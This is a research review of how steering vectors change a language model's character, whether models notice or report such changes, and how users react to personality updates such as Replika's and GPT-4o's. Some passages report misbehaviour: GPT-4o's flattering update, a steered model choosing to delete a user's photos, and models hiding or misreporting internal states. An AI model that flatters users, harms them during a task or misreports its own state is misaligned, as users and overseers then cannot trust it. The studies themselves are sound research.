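When the sadism vector was finally turned off, the model treated the father's cruelty as part of the plot and invented a rescue to get him out of it, rather than returning to the father as he is in the film. It built on the false claim because that claim was now part of the text. Something similar could happen to the baker. If her adviser, on a rashly optimistic setting, told her that the landlord was bound to lower the rent, it might produce sober figures after the setting returned to normal but still assume the lower rent.

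This is a single selected example from a small model, with no unsteered essay for comparison. Some of the slips, such as Marlin becoming "Martin" near the end, could have happened without steering. Sadism is also a far more drastic change than a step down in warmth.

### A controller that adjusts the character at every turn

PERSONA, the framework from Feng and colleagues, adjusts the model's traits automatically. Before each reply, the model makes an extra pass to read a description of its character and the latest message, then predicts a strength between −2 and +2 for each Big Five trait. The software ignores strengths from −0.5 to +0.5, multiplies each remaining trait's vector by its strength, and adds the sum to the model's activations as it writes.

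For example, if the prediction is 1.5 for nervous, −1 for dependable and 0.3 for inventive, the software adds 1.5 times the nervous vector, subtracts the dependable vector and ignores inventiveness, because 0.3 is below the cut-off. The cut-off keeps small fluctuations from affecting the character, but it also means that when a prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.6 between two messages, the amount added jumps from zero to 0.6 times the trait's vector.

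To test the method, the researchers wrote 100 dialogues of eight scenes each, with a fixed character and a changing emotion. In one scene, Marcus, who runs a food truck, hears about a local association while his queue grows and he hasn't started preparing for tomorrow. He is supposed to sound overwhelmed. In the unsteered reply, he is composed and says he wants to join. In the steered one, he begins "Yeah, yeah, I hear you", complains about a failing generator and a health inspector, and says it's tough to commit. The steered Marcus sounds more harassed but also less keen to join.

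The judges chose between a steered and an unsteered reply to the same scene. The steered reply won 73% to 91% of the comparisons overall, depending on the model. It won only 48% to 61% on information fidelity, which covers the depth and relevance of the content, so the method improved the performance much more than the content.

One of the criteria, role consistency, covered contradictions across turns, and the steered replies won 73% to 91% of those comparisons too. But a win rate shows only which reply the judges preferred, so one version of Marcus would still win even if both contradicted something he had said three scenes earlier. Comparing steered replies with unsteered ones also doesn't show whether readjusting the strengths at every turn made the character less steady than one well-chosen fixed setting would have.

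The controller did make little adjustment in some cases, predicting strengths near zero on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. An adviser built this way might answer a plain question about tax with almost no adjustment, then shift sharply when the baker wrote that she was in despair about the lease. A shift would be awkward at that point, because warmth training reduced accuracy most when users were sad.

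### Testing continuity across a change

Nobody appears to have run the most direct test of continuity, which is to change a setting, change it back, and compare the model with one whose setting never changed. The comparison is essential because character drifts in long conversations, sometimes even under constant steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) held steering constant over 20 turns. The paper's own method kept a combined score for trait expression and fluency at 80%, but other steering methods drifted.

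Both runs need the same user messages, so researchers have to write them in advance. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), a study of how much of a persona lingers in a conversation, offers a model. Its scripts contain five user messages that make sense whatever the assistant says, and a version of the fifth that can also stand alone in a new conversation.

For the baker's adviser, a researcher might leave warmth unsteered for five turns, steer it down for five, and then switch the steering off. Let U be the average warmth score at turn 11 in the untouched run, R the score in the run that has returned to normal, and R′ the score when the software first reprocesses the returned run's transcript without steering. Then

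total residue = R − U

residue from the words = R′ − U

residue from the stored numbers = R − R′

If U is 60, R is 52 and R′ is 54, the adviser is still 8 points too cold. The 6 points between U and R′ come from its earlier replies, and the 2 points between R′ and R come from storage. The right remedy depends on the size of each part, because reprocessing the conversation removes only the 2 points from storage. Repeating the measurement at later turns would show how long the coldness lasts.

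A small study could easily find no significant difference simply because its scores were noisy. To show that the character came back, the researcher has to decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, then show that the plausible range of differences lies within that limit. Vitenko (2026) did this for accuracy in *VERS*, a method for shortening a model's reasoning, setting a tolerance of two percentage points before testing for losses. The same approach would suit measurements of warmth.

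The speed of change needs a test too. A researcher could lower warmth in a single step in one run and over ten turns in another, then compare the two once both had reached the same setting. Berg and Kaiser offer a hint that timing matters. When the total amount of steering was held constant, one concentrated exposure tended to affect the later choice more than several weaker ones. A researcher could also measure the adviser at medium warmth on the way down and again on the way up. If the two scores differed, the setting alone would no longer determine the trait, and a calibration curve from fresh conversations would mislead the developer. The published work on fading strengths covers single replies, and nobody seems to have tried this across the turns of a conversation.

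The baker cares more about whether the adviser keeps its opinions and promises than about its warmth scores. Before the change, the adviser might advise her against the lease and promise to point out any cost she has missed. After the change, she would ask about the lease again and submit a budget that leaves out insurance. The researcher would count how often the adviser gave the same advice and kept its promise, then compare that with the run in which the setting stayed the same, since models sometimes reverse themselves for no reason. None of the studies of changing settings has run this test.

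A high survival rate could still be misleading, because the model has access to its earlier advice and may simply repeat it. So the researcher should also ask the lease question in a fresh conversation at the new setting, with the same facts. If the advice is still "don't sign" in the old conversation but "sign" in the new one, the apparent consistency comes from the transcript, and the advice the baker gets depends on whether she first asked before or after she moved the control.

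## Whether a model notices and correctly describes the change

The baker could skip the experiments and ask her adviser whether it has become softer on her since yesterday. If the adviser is one coherent agent, its answer should roughly match its current behavior. The steady self-reports in the ADHD study could have come straight from the persona instructions. A steering vector gives the model no instructions to read, so it tests self-description more directly.

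### Expressing an emotion without reporting it

Banayeeanzade and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards emotions and had it both write open-ended answers and pick its current emotional state from a randomly ordered list of labels. With one vector added at every layer, 52.6% of the open-ended answers carried the intended emotion, but the model never picked that emotion from the list. With a different vector added at two middle layers, 74.5% of the open-ended answers carried the intended emotion, and the model picked it from the list 98.6% of the time.

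The two cases differed in which layers were steered, but also in the text used to make the vector, the tokens that supplied the activations, and the steering strength. Comparing them therefore doesn't establish that steering every layer stops a model from describing its own state. Other results from the same experiment help to separate the effects of these differences.

| Layers steered | Text behind the vector | Tokens used | Strength | Emotion in open answers | Emotion picked from list | Fluency (1–5) |
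|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Questions that evoke emotion | Last | 0.55 | 52.6% | 0% | 4.7 |
| All | Everyday sentences made emotional | Last | 0.55 | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.5 |
| All | Everyday sentences made emotional | Last | 0.80 | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 |
| All | Labelled text by real users | All | 0.55 | 69.9% | 74.8% | 1.6 |
| Two middle | Labelled text by real users | Last | 5 | 61.5% | 51.0% | 3.7 |
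| Two middle | Labelled text by real users | All | 5 | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 |

The fourth and sixth rows give the fairest comparison of layers because they use the same kind of vector. Steering two layers gave better self-reports and far better prose than steering every layer, though the model still picked the right emotion three times out of four with every layer steered. The fifth and sixth rows differ only in the tokens used, and correct self-reports rose from 51.0% to 98.6% between them. So the layers probably matter, but the way researchers build the vector matters at least as much.

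The format of the question matters too. One open-ended task asked the model to describe its current feelings in its own words, and the others had it invent a memory or finish an ambiguous story. The 52.6% therefore includes some self-descriptions, so the gap isn't purely between behaviour and self-report. Random guessing would sometimes have produced the intended emotion, so a score of 0% suggests that the model kept choosing something else. This may be because a habit from training determines a one-word answer, while a paragraph gives the vector many more words to influence.

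Models that got their emotion from a prompt picked it from the list every time. This is unsurprising, since the prompt named the emotion.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

A model's self-description can also change while its behaviour stays the same. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be agreeable, and the models' agreeableness scores on a Big Five questionnaire rose sharply. The researchers measured sycophancy by asking each model about a moral dilemma twice, the second time with a user's contrary opinion attached, and checking whether it switched sides. The agreeable persona had no detectable effect on sycophancy (p = 0.67).

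Results from moral dilemmas are not very reassuring, because the dilemmas have no correct answer and Ibrahim and colleagues found lower accuracy when they prompted models to be warm. It is safer to conclude that a model's description of itself as agreeable is poor evidence of whether it will give in to a user. Across all their behavioural tasks, Han and colleagues found that only about 24% of the links between self-reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, when chance would give 50%. For the largest Qwen model, the figure was 82%.

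Models' self-reports can disagree with human ratings even when the questionnaire is designed for models rather than people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) presents 300 items about chatbot behavior, such as adding disclaimers nobody requested. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' replies. The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was only 0.09, though it reached 0.40 for verbosity. People and LLM judges agreed more closely, at 0.51, so there were real differences to describe. People rated caution most consistently, yet its correlation with self-report was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded.

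Contreras also found that self-reports of responsiveness, a broad measure of being a helpful assistant, correlated at 0.53 with scores from LLM judges but at only 0.18 with scores from people. A company that checked its model's self-description against an LLM judge could therefore think the description more accurate than its customers would.

These correlations compare different models, so they don't show whether a single model's answers would change if someone changed its warmth. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) came closer to testing this in *Don't Ask*, where eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters rated how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, from 0 to 9. Steering a model along the matching direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. The average difference between steering down and steering up was 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on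 the state.

The ratings respond to steering, but they aren't specific to the state being rated. When the researchers measured each state from the activations, a rating followed its own state more closely than any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating mostly followed interest.

Asking the question also changed the states being measured. A question about happiness shifted them by a median of three standard deviations, and so did a question about the length of the last reply. The ratings tracked the state after the question much better than the state before it. If the baker asked her adviser to rate its warmth, the rating might well change with the warmth slider, but it might also change with other sliders, and it would mostly describe the adviser's state after she asked.

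### Concept injection

Noticing interference is harder for a model than reporting a state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this ability using concept injection, which steers a model towards an idea the researcher has chosen. To build a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. Lindsey then added the vector to the model's activations while it answered a prompt explaining that researchers could inject thoughts and asking whether it detected one.

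A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. The last condition is important because a model that has already written about the concept can infer the injection from its own text, as any reader could.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly identified the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. When Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting any thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models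 tested and are now several generations old, so newer models may do better.

The prompt helped a great deal. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the concept. This test is closer to the baker's situation, since nobody would have warned her adviser that its warmth might change.

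Steering could also make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey checked for this by asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and injection didn't produce more yeses. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports a different result for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, injection made the model more inclined to say yes by almost exactly the same amount whether it was asked if it had detected a thought or if humans can breathe underwater. Asking only the first question would have made the model seem to have an ability it lacked.

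### How detection works inside a model

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies how models detect injections, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. When asked, the model says by default that it detects nothing, and a set of features in its later layers, which the researchers call gates, promotes that answer. An injection activates many features in earlier layers, each of which provides weak evidence of a change. Together they suppress the gates, which allows the model to report the injection. When the researchers returned the gates to their unsteered values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

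Gemma's base model, which has had no assistant training, claimed to detect injected thoughts about as often without an injection as with one. OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from each stage of training, and useful detection first appeared after preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse replies. Ordinary training on example replies didn't produce it.

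Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. Consistent with this, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that open models could often detect that something had happened but not identify what. The models then made up an answer, usually a common, concrete word such as "apple". An adviser like this might tell the baker that something about it had changed and then name the wrong trait.

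Models may also detect more than they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that removing Gemma's refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Training that teaches a model to deny having thoughts may suppress true reports along with false ones.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar gap in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They injected concepts into an earlier part of the conversation, so the model could detect them only from traces left in its stored keys and values. The model normally denied any injection, even though its intermediate layers showed clear signs of one. After the researchers added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model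 can therefore have access to traces of an earlier setting even when it denies them.

### The case against calling it introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that none of this establishes introspection in the strong sense, which they say requires two things. The report must depend on something inside the model that nobody could recover from the input alone, and the model must represent something about its own internal states, not merely be affected by them. They point out that every answer a model gives depends on its activations, yet nobody thinks a model is introspecting when it classifies a film review as positive.

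Concept injection meets the first condition because the vector isn't in the input. The second is harder to meet. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" were true on exactly the same occasions, so a high score doesn't show which of them the model detected. A rule that printed a warning whenever the activations grew too large would also score well, without representing anything about itself.

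To distinguish the two explanations, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This should put the model into an unusual state without anyone editing its activations directly. In the original format, where the model could report either an injection or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B did about as well as Claude had, or better. But they also reported injections on many of the trials where only the prompt had changed.

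The researchers then gave the models a third option, which was to attribute the oddity to the text. Llama's answers were near chance and leaned towards "injection". Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely passed the two-option test but also failed the three-option one. Another Qwen model almost never reported an intervention in any condition.

They also re-examined experiments in which models learn from examples to predict labels that researchers have derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words predicted the labels at least as well as the models did, so those experiments don't meet even the first condition.

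The strongest evidence on Lindsey's side comes from a different experiment, which injected a concept while the model processed the words of an unrelated sentence, then asked either what the model was thinking about or what the sentence said. All the Claude models did much better than chance, so an injected concept doesn't simply merge with the text. But each question told the model which of the two to report, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could trace a strange idea to its source without being told where to look. The open models failed at that task. Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on Claude because only Anthropic can steer it.

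The work on gates and evidence makes it unlikely that Gemma succeeds because of a bias towards answering yes. It doesn't answer the main objection, though, because a circuit that switches off a default "no" when the activations look odd is roughly what one would expect of an anomaly detector.

I think the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Lindsey claims only a limited, unreliable ability, defined by its function, and leaves open whether it resembles human self-awareness. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models can't introspect, and they add that passing the three-option test wouldn't prove that models can. The evidence supports saying that some models carry an internal signal that something is unusual and can occasionally report it before it shows in their text, but not that they can tell an adjusted trait from a strange prompt.

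An alarm that signals only that something is off might still be useful to the baker. Unfortunately, a good warmth control keeps the activations close to those of ordinary warm replies, so it is probably the kind of change least likely to set off the alarm.

### Moods that a model acts on but doesn't report

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, used directions for pain, sadness and fear in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models. The pain direction separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of other bad feelings, and steering along it doesn't establish that a model feels anything. The models did a neutral task while being steered, then answered a question about what had changed, with options that included pain, sadness, fear and "nothing".

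As in the experiments of Berg and Kaiser, a second version of each trial kept the model's words and removed the steering from the stored numbers. The models gave almost the same reports in both versions. In 106 of 108 comparisons on the two smaller models, the steered state never led to a correct report that the words alone had not.

A simple classifier reading the activations just before the report could still tell pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy, so the information was available. After brief training, the models reported the state correctly on every new task in nearly every condition. The state also affected the models' choices. When the larger Qwen model had to choose between a button that would delete a user's photographs and one that would turn on a desk lamp, it chose to delete the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain direction and 16% to 29% under the sadness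 direction.

These silent models are hard to reconcile with the 98.6% from PsySET, which Ferrara also worked on. Both experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and steered it at about the same depth. PsySET's model was presumably still being steered as it answered, whereas Ferrara's main tests switched the vector off for the question. But when Ferrara left the vector on at a moderate strength, Llama answered "nothing" in 93.6% of reports under the pain direction and never named pain.

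At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself and in 38.3% of its judgements of a neutral passage by someone else. The vector was affecting every emotional judgement, whoever it was about. Something similar could account for part of PsySET's 98.6%, since a model steered towards joy may pick "joy" from a list whatever the question is. A researcher could test this by having the steered model choose an emotion for a neutral paragraph about kitchen tables as well as for itself.

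Leakage of this kind doesn't explain all the results, because in 6 of 20 comparisons the models named sadness or fear more often for themselves than for the neutral passage, by 2 to 30 points. The different source texts and answer options could also explain some of the gap between the experiments.

In Ferrara's most practical result, an unsteered model read the strongly steered answers as someone else's writing and recognised fear in 62% to 78% of those written under the fear direction. If the baker suspects her adviser's manner has changed, she would probably do better to show the conversation to another model or a friend than to ask the adviser.

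### Training a model to detect steering

A developer could also train the model to notice the change. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models on injections of 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. The best detector, Qwen2.5 32B, reported 95.5% of the injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2%. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3%. None of the models reported an injection when there was none.

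Their explanation for why this should be learnable is a formula for how far a steered state stands out from ordinary variation:

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here α is the steering strength, v is the vector, and Σ describes how much the activations normally vary from prompt to prompt. In the two-number example, v is (3, −1). Suppose the first number normally varies by about 3 and the second by about 0.5, independently of each other. At a strength of 1, the result is √(3²/3² + 1²/0.5²) = √5, or about 2.2. Most of that comes from the change to the second number, which is smaller but large relative to how much that number normally varies. Similarly, a warmth vector may be harder to notice than its length suggests, since conversations presumably vary a lot in warmth already.

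The trained detectors also worked well only on vectors similar to those used in training. When the researchers built vectors for the same kind of concepts by other methods, detection rates were 64% or higher for those that pointed in much the same direction as the training vectors and below 10% for the rest. Ferrara found the same weakness in models trained to report some states and tested on others. The models mostly reported nothing or gave the wrong label. To notice a warmth control, a model would therefore need training on similar vectors.

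The training also lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on a set of school maths problems from 82.8% to 13.0%, although the Qwen models lost less. Noticing the steering did not help the models resist it. When the researchers steered them towards wrong answers to factual questions, all five models tested gave the wrong answer more often after the training than before. In Gemma, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because strong steering turned the original models' answers into gibberish, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly.

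### Recovering from irrelevant steering

Some models resist steering without any such training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five models 38 prompts asking them to explain ordinary things, and steered them towards unrelated topics at every word. They set the steering strength for each topic so that a model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 for answering the question. An LLM judge then looked for replies in which the model openly started again, with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right", and did better on the next attempt. The researchers call this behaviour Endogenous Steering Resistance.

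In one example, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards the topic of body positions. The model first discussed standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sound explanation of probability. This second attempt still contained an irrelevant reference to the physics of light.

When steered, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its replies and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models, from the Llama and Gemma families, improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. The test included only one large model, so its size, design and training could each explain the difference.

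A model that restarts its reply under steering may be responding to the off-topic text it has just written rather than sensing the steering itself. To check, McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of derailed replies and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. The off-topic text was enough to prompt a correction, and steering hindered it.

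Recent on-topic text only partly explains how the model stays on topic after correcting itself. In a further test, steered text scored 8.7 for relevance with nothing on-topic before it, 30.4 after an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own corrections. Recent on-topic words therefore account for about half of the recovery. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from some internal process that opposes the steering vector. When the researchers switched off 26 features associated with self-correction, successful recoveries fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, so those features contribute but are far from the whole cause.

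The experiment gives little reason to expect models to resist a warmth setting in this way, though such resistance would make the setting unreliable. The researchers deliberately excluded abstract steering directions and those the prompt would activate anyway. Warmth is abstract, and nearly any reply to a worried person involves some of it. A warm answer about rent stays on topic, so it contains no stray mentions of body positions for the model to notice and correct. The models in the experiment also recovered by returning to the topic, and an adviser could break off and return to the lease while remaining just as warm.

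Resistance to a wanted trait change would more likely be silent, and this measure counts only restarts that appear in the model's text. Silent resistance would show up as a trait score that changes little as the strength of the adjustment rises, like the "self-interested" score in the tests by Feng and colleagues. A developer worried that a model will resist its warmth control would therefore learn more from how the warmth score changes with the control's strength than from how often "wait" appears in the model's output.

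## What users notice and how it affects their trust

If a model can't be relied on to report a change in its own character, users have to notice the change themselves and then decide whether they still trust the model. Their reaction may depend on whether they made the change or someone else made it for them.

In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied trait changes that users make themselves. They recruited 60 people online, nearly all of whom had used chatbots before, and gave them a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It had eight five-position sliders, for decency, profoundness, instability, vibrancy, engagement, neuroticism, serviceability (helpfulness) and subservience.

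With every message, the software added the sliders' current settings to the prompt, along with a description of each position. Some descriptions covered much more than tone. At the lowest decency setting the model could insult the user, and at the highest subservience setting it always agreed with them.

Each participant had three conversations of six turns. In the informational task, they talked through the stress of a looming deadline. In the emotional task, they discussed a nightmare in which a giant talking sandwich chased them through their old school. In the appraisal task, they worked out how to lead a team with one idle member. They set all eight sliders before each conversation and could move one after each turn.

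### What people adjusted

The researchers used a clustering algorithm to group people by how they moved the sliders. Some kept their settings fairly steady, some experimented and often turned traits up over time, and some moved traits up and down in reaction to the replies. In the informational task, 63% were experimenters, although the paper's discussion contradicts this result by describing most people in the task as steady. In the emotional task, 63% adjusted traits in reaction to the replies. In the appraisal task, 48% were steady and 33% were experimenters.

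Since everyone did all three tasks, many people must have changed their approach from one task to the next. Some of these changes may have come from curiosity, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants had eight sliders and an hour to use them, and probably wanted to see what they did.

Engagement and decency changed least between the start and end of a conversation. Participants also called engagement noticeable or relevant more often than any other trait, with 39 to 43 of the 60 choosing it, depending on the task. Neuroticism, subservience and instability changed most, although few participants called neuroticism or instability relevant. The researchers think that people treated engagement and decency as basic requirements and used the other three traits to correct a chatbot that had become annoying. This is plausible, but they measured net change, so a participant who raised decency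 by two positions and later lowered it by two would count as not having changed it.

A quarter of the participants, 15 people, said the sliders had little effect, even though the model was prompted to make the differences between positions obvious. If people can miss changes that are meant to be obvious, they could easily miss it when a business makes its AI adviser slightly less warm without telling them.

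A change in a chatbot's personality can also affect how users see their own situation. One participant found the chatbot harsh during the leadership task and said "it was affecting how I see my team and my ability to lead". This participant noticed the effect and could correct for it, but someone who didn't notice might have concluded that they were a poor leader.

Participants also had trouble predicting how several settings would combine. Eight sliders with five positions each allow 390,625 combinations, and one person found it hard to imagine their combined effect. Seven people suggested ready-made personalities as starting points, and others wanted a label such as "Blunt Expert" to describe the current mixture. One participant was annoyed by how long it took to get an answer, but this was unrelated to the sliders, since the prompt had told the model to save its full recommendation for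 the sixth turn.

### A small rise in trust

Before the study, participants rated their trust in AI systems in general at an average of 3.57 out of 5. Afterwards, they rated their trust in this chatbot at an average of 3.85. The difference of 0.28 points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.40), and Jayasiriwardene and colleagues suggest that using the system increased people's trust.

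The comparison is weak evidence for this because the first rating is about AI systems in general and the second is about this chatbot. A higher second rating doesn't necessarily mean that participants came to trust AI systems more. For example, one statement in the first questionnaire was that developers of AI systems are trustworthy. A participant could doubt this about AI companies and still trust the university researchers who built this chatbot.

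The study also had no group that used a chatbot with a fixed personality. GPT-4.1 with one sensible personality might have scored just as well, which would mean the sliders added nothing. The trust questionnaire included statements about predictability, probably the part of trust most at risk from adjustable traits, but the paper reports only the overall average. No questionnaire item covered whether the chatbot still seemed like the same one after a change.

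Training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate, so even if people do trust a warmer chatbot more, that trust might be misplaced.

### When Replika's companions changed

Participants in the slider study made every change themselves, to a chatbot they had just started using. In February 2023, by contrast, the company behind Replika, an AI companion app, changed users' existing companions without warning. Italy's data protection authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could reach sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, and companions that used to take part now replied "let's change the subject".

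De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from the weeks before and after the update. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day. This was partly because people were posting more overall, but the negative share also rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen slightly over the same weeks of 2022. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63 (0.13% to 0.65% of the total), and those containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321.

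The researchers also read 100 of the posts their software had classed as sad. In 60 of them the writer was sad about changes to their Replika, and in 40 the writer felt they had lost it altogether. In a survey from the same project, described in the review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, users who perceived a change in their companion's identity reported more mourning and worse mental health.

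People who post on Reddit are probably more upset than those who don't. These users had also lost both a feature and a familiar character, and the posts don't show how much each loss upset them. Still, the posts suggest that many users saw the update as something that had happened to their companion, not just to an app.

In March 2023 the company let users who had joined before February return to their original companions. De Freitas and colleagues tested this remedy in an experiment with 320 users of AI companion apps. Participants imagined that an update had left their companion either unchanged or cold and uninterested in spending time with them. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the earlier version. All participants then rated how much they would mourn, on a scale up to 100.

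| Companion after the update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Colder | 50.6 | 39.0 |
| Effect of the change | 42.1 | 22.8 |

Offering people the option to go back reduced the effect by nearly half. However, about 40% of that reduction came from a higher score for the unchanged companion, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden change.

People with the option to go back were also less inclined to see the cold companion as a different one. The researchers had predicted that these people would perceive the same loss of identity but mourn it less. Perhaps participants were judging whether the old companion was gone for good, and the option meant that it wasn't. Even with the option, people rated the cold companion 70 for loss of identity, compared with 23 for the unchanged one.

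People can also notice a change of identity without minding it much. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 302 users imagined various updates to a companion. They gave a companion that had become much better at understanding language a loss of identity score of 46, compared with 18 for an unchanged companion, but the mourning score rose only from 14 to 21. When the improvement allowed the companion to be in love with more than 600 other users at once, the scores were 57 for loss of identity and 40 for mourning.

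These updates were all imagined, and reading that a companion has become cold is different from experiencing the change. The coldness was also a rejection, a far more drastic change than the baker's adviser leaving out its congratulations.

### A flattering update and the loss of GPT-4o

The first of two disputed changes to ChatGPT was an update to GPT-4o, then its default model, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company withdrew the update because the model had become overly flattering or agreeable. The version on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), explains that the company had wanted a more intuitive default personality but had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

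Nobody seems to have measured how this episode affected users' trust or whether users felt they were talking to a different model. But it suggests another weakness in the slider study, because if flattery can improve short-term feedback, it can also raise scores on a trust questionnaire given at the end of a one-hour session. In its response, OpenAI promised users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour, and the later tone menus partly fulfil that promise.

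The second change drew a much larger protest. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 of these posts, written by 381 accounts over nine days. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. One user wrote that using the new model was "like meeting a new person". Another, who had a companion called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". On Chalmers's thread view, Rui could have survived the switch if the new model had taken over the conversation, but this user disagreed.

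Loss of choice was also a common complaint. Posts that mentioned it were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%). This is almost true by definition, since complaining about losing a choice is much like claiming a right to it. The result for grief is more informative. Posts that explicitly described losing a choice were hardly more likely than others to use the language of grief and betrayal (15.3% against 13.6%). Only 72 posts were this explicit, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

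Replika's users seem to have taken their loss harder. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) summarises a comparison of Reddit posts about the two updates. Both caused a backlash, but the posts about Replika showed more sadness, signs of poor mental health and mentions of total loss. For both products, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were the most likely to long for its return. Someone who uses an adviser only to check figures would probably react more mildly.

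Users can correctly notice that a model's character has changed but misidentify which trait changed. Many called GPT-4o's successors cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such claims by comparing generations of GPT models and concluded that something other than empathy had changed.

### Control, warning and the change itself

One explanation for all these cases is that people care less about whether the character stays the same than about controlling changes or being warned of them. They would then accept a change they made themselves or knew was coming, and feel inconsistency mainly when someone else made a change without warning.

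Some evidence suggests that users may mind personality changes less when they control them or can reverse them. People in the slider study repeatedly adjusted a chatbot's personality, and their reported complaints were about weak effects, rudeness and slow answers, not about the chatbot turning into someone else. In the Replika experiment, the option to go back reduced mourning. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, paraphrases a user who called GPT-5 a disaster but felt better after finding the older models in the settings.

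But the slider study and the updates differ in more than whether users controlled the change. The slider participants had known their chatbot for only minutes and expected it to change because that was the point of the study. They might have been just as relaxed if the researchers had moved the sliders for them.

The Replika experiment is a better test, and in it the change itself mattered more than control. Even when users could undo the change, a colder companion raised mourning by 23 points. When the companion did not change, mourning was low with or without that option. Undoing a change the company made is only one kind of control. Letting users choose the change themselves might have a larger effect.

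The protests over GPT-4o are less clear evidence of the same effect. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to classify them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 29% users' rights.

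Wu also covers how OpenAI switches models in mid-conversation. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could do this when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. A user who had confided in one character could therefore get a reply from another. Among posts that opposed interventions in the model's behaviour, 39% mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement, 30% style or quality, and only 15% users' rights. These people seem to have objected mainly to what the model had become, rather than to their lack of control. The figures are provisional, because Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, on 200 posts.

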